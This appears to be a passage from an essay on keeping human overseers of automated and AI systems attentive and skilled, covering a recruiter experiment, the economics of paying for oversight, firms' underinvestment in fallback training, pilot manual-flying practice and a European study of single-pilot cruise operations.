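| AI fails in | Checking a correct answer teaches nothing | It teaches half as much as a failure | It teaches as much as a failure |
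|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 67% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% of cases | 91% | 65% | 50% |
| 1% of cases | 99% | 66% | 50% |

In the middle column, cutting the AI's failure rate to a tenth raises the share by about two percentage points. A department that wants to keep its radiologists skilled might therefore do better to make checking more instructive, for instance by having them commit to a reading before they see the AI's.

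### Paying people to stay attentive

An operator trained perfectly last month can still be inattentive today. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI advice makes people try less hard. He hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each assessed 44 applicants for a software job on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers.

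He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with advice that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or nearly perfect, and told them which they had. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback. These are the results for the other 32, adjusted for differences between the recruiters:

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
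| Decided correctly | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The one-percentage-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. The group with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point scale that also took account of the recruiters' confidence, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

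In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the recruiters with better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, although Dell'Acqua describes them as falling asleep at the wheel. The experiment is stronger evidence that people work harder when advice is visibly flawed than that they stop working when it is good.

Jason Collins (2024) instead concludes in *Human-AI collaboration* that the employer would have done best without the recruiters, since the better AI was right 85% of the time by itself and the recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time. He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions differed in wording as well as in numbers (one AI had performed "very well" and the other "well"), so nobody can tell which difference the recruiters responded to.

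Collins is right about this task, in which people had little to add. But the experiment is weaker evidence of how well people can take over when automation fails, because Dell'Acqua never took the AI away to see how the recruiters would manage. People also have far more reason to pay attention to an AI that is wrong 15% of the time than to an autopilot that fails once in 10,000 hours.

#### Rewards for rare catches

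As an AI becomes more reliable and its failures rarer, the pay needed to keep people consistently attentive rises sharply, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A rational manager may therefore choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, or give up on oversight and accept occasional failures.

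Suppose a careful check costs a worker 50 cents' worth of effort and always catches an error, and the worker receives a reward for each correct result. Checking changes the result only when the AI is wrong, so it pays only if

reward × chance that the AI is wrong ≥ 50 cents

A reward of $5 per correct result is enough to make checking worthwhile for the worker if the AI is wrong one time in ten, but the reward has to be $500 if the AI is wrong one time in a thousand. The worker would have got nearly all of those results right without checking. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that under any scheme that pays only for accuracy, the necessary payment grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

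One way to keep workers checking an AI's answers is to plant errors. If the employer makes the AI give a wrong answer in 5% of cases and pays $10 for each one the worker catches, checking an answer earns the worker 50 cents on average, however reliable the AI is. Because the worker can't tell planted errors from real ones, they have a reason to check every answer.

Planting cases with known answers works well for labelling data, the example Yin and colleagues use, because the employer can correct those cases afterwards. Nobody would plant faults in an airliner carrying passengers. Bainbridge also warned that operators stop trusting a computer that fails more often than it has to. The worker in these models cares only about pay and effort, whereas a pilot is on board the aircraft and has their own safety at stake. Pilots' attention still drifts, but probably not because they have calculated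 that watching isn't worth the effort.

### Who pays and who bears the loss

At the plant with 10 takeovers a year, 15% of takeovers fail. A training programme that costs 0.5 a year would cut that share to 5% and prevent a loss of 1, so it is clearly worth buying when everyone's losses are counted. But if the owners bear only 30% of any loss, and injured workers, neighbours and customers bear the rest, the programme saves the owners 0.3. That is less than it costs them, so they don't buy it. Legal liability can shift more of the loss back to the owners.

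Gan and Gan find the same effect in a simulation of a company that maintains its own checking staff. When the company bears all the harm from missed errors, its staff can catch 50% of errors at the moment the automated checker fails. When the company bears only 30% of the harm, its staff can catch 23% of errors.

A company that bears the full loss may still let its fallback weaken. Gan and Gan simulated such companies with checkers of different quality, and let each choose the amount of practice that minimised its total expected cost:

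| | Weakest checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors missed on average over the long run | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| Errors missed during outages | 23.0% | 41.3% |

The company with the best checker stops routine practice. This makes sense by its own accounting, because it misses fewer errors overall. But it does much worse during an outage, especially at the start, before retraining takes effect. These results come from chosen assumptions rather than measurements of real companies, but they show that a company can perform well on average and still have a very poor fallback. Requiring this company to catch at least half of all errors during any outage would add about 15% to its costs.

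The company cannot put off the expense by promising to retrain staff when the checker fails. If skill fades by 10% a period and new training takes four periods to help, the staff have to make four decisions with the skill they already have. To still have enough skill for the fourth, they need to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times what the job requires.

Skilled people can also leave. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that a firm in a competitive market has no reason to pay for training in skills that are useful everywhere, because workers can take those skills to a rival. Workers instead pay for the training through lower wages. Singh and colleagues apply this to firms whose AI outperforms their workers. If workers cannot move, a firm that wants them as a fallback gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most to gain. If they can move and wages are standardised,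 practice becomes a way to attract staff, and the firm may give most of it to people who are already skilled. That could leave the weakest operators least prepared for a failure.

Another reason to underinvest in practice is that skill fades slowly. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, examine the trade-off between immediate productivity and the gradual loss of workers' skill. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), one of their results is that workers can end up worse off than without AI if whoever decides how much to use it has a shorter time horizon than the workers do. *The Capability Transfer* extends this to whole organisations. A manager who cuts practice sees the savings at once, but the loss of skill isn't recorded in any accounts and may become visible only under a successor.

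### Practice at work and in simulators

The cheapest way to keep operators in practice is to have them work by hand during normal operations. Bainbridge suggested doing this for a short period in every shift. Airlines could do the same, but many have discouraged manual flying. *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes a pilots' forum where one participant complained that the industry expects crews to rescue a malfunctioning aircraft by hand, yet normally requires them to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing.

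In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to include more manual flying. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's Inspector General reported, in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, that the agency could not easily determine how often airline pilots flew by hand and had no adequate process for assessing their manual skills or their ability to monitor automation. The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time.

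Some rules set a minimum amount of recent experience. Gan and Gan report that a US airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Shifts and landings are easy to count, but a pilot can make three good landings without having to diagnose a problem that the autopilot is masking. The reactor rules come closer to testing readiness because they also require an annual operating test and yearly practice of specified abnormal events.

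Pilots need a simulator to practise upsets, in which an aircraft reaches an extreme attitude or speed that nobody intended. Suppose an airline with 5,000 pilots gives each two-pilot crew four extra hours a year, at an illustrative cost of $1,000 an hour including the pilots' time. The total is $10 million a year. If a crash costs $1 billion, the training pays for itself by preventing one crash a century. No airline could tell from its own record whether the training was achieving that, which is a good reason for regulators to set the requirement instead of letting each airline decide what to spend.

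Some useful practice can be done without an expensive simulator. According to Bainbridge, a very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and only fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. Still pictures of a control panel are enough for faults that operators can recognise from steady readings. Faults that appear as changes over time, including masked faults, need a simulator with changing readings. A useful exercise for masked faults would keep the main reading normal while the controller's corrections slowly grew, without telling the trainee that anything was wrong.

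Simulators cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to concentrate on general strategies. She found it ironic to teach operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. At the 2012 forum, Woods said that researchers had been recommending since the mid-1990s that pilots practise cascades of unexpected events, and that the industry had still not taken the recommendation seriously.

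### One pilot at the controls

Some experts want to spend more on the human fallback, but aircraft manufacturers have proposed using fewer pilots on long flights. Under their plan for "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace laboratories to find out whether this could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety.

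People can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking, so a sleeping pilot would be of little use in a fast emergency. The captain of China Airlines 006 had less than four minutes between the engine trouble and the loss of control. The procedure in the simulator experiments required a pilot who had just woken to wait 15 minutes before acting or helping with decisions, and most participants in one experiment found this hard to obey. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask.

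The pilot left in the cockpit would have nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated flight, a lone pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only when the colleague returned. A second pilot also notices when the first becomes ill, after about 90 seconds on average in one simulation study. Existing sensors detect illness less reliably. The lone pilot would also probably need the toilet during the planned 150-minute solo period, since healthy pilots go about every two hours on average.

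Some evidence was more favourable to solo cruising. Crews whose rest had been interrupted handled an engine fire as well as other crews, although only a few took part and the second pilot was already awake when the fire began. The manufacturers also had not given Rutten and colleagues details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot. The study therefore shows that the case for solo cruising is unproven, but not that the practice is dangerous.

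EASA accepted that it could not recommend single-pilot operations without further research and new technology, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The pilots' federation IFALPA, whose members' jobs are at stake, agrees with the study's conclusion and doubts that anyone could ever manage the risks well enough.

The financial case also looked weak. Airlines would need new procedures and training, as well as equipment to detect a sick pilot, keep the aircraft safe until the other pilot returns, and help that pilot catch up. Rutten and colleagues expected savings only if regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and found no sign of plans to do that.
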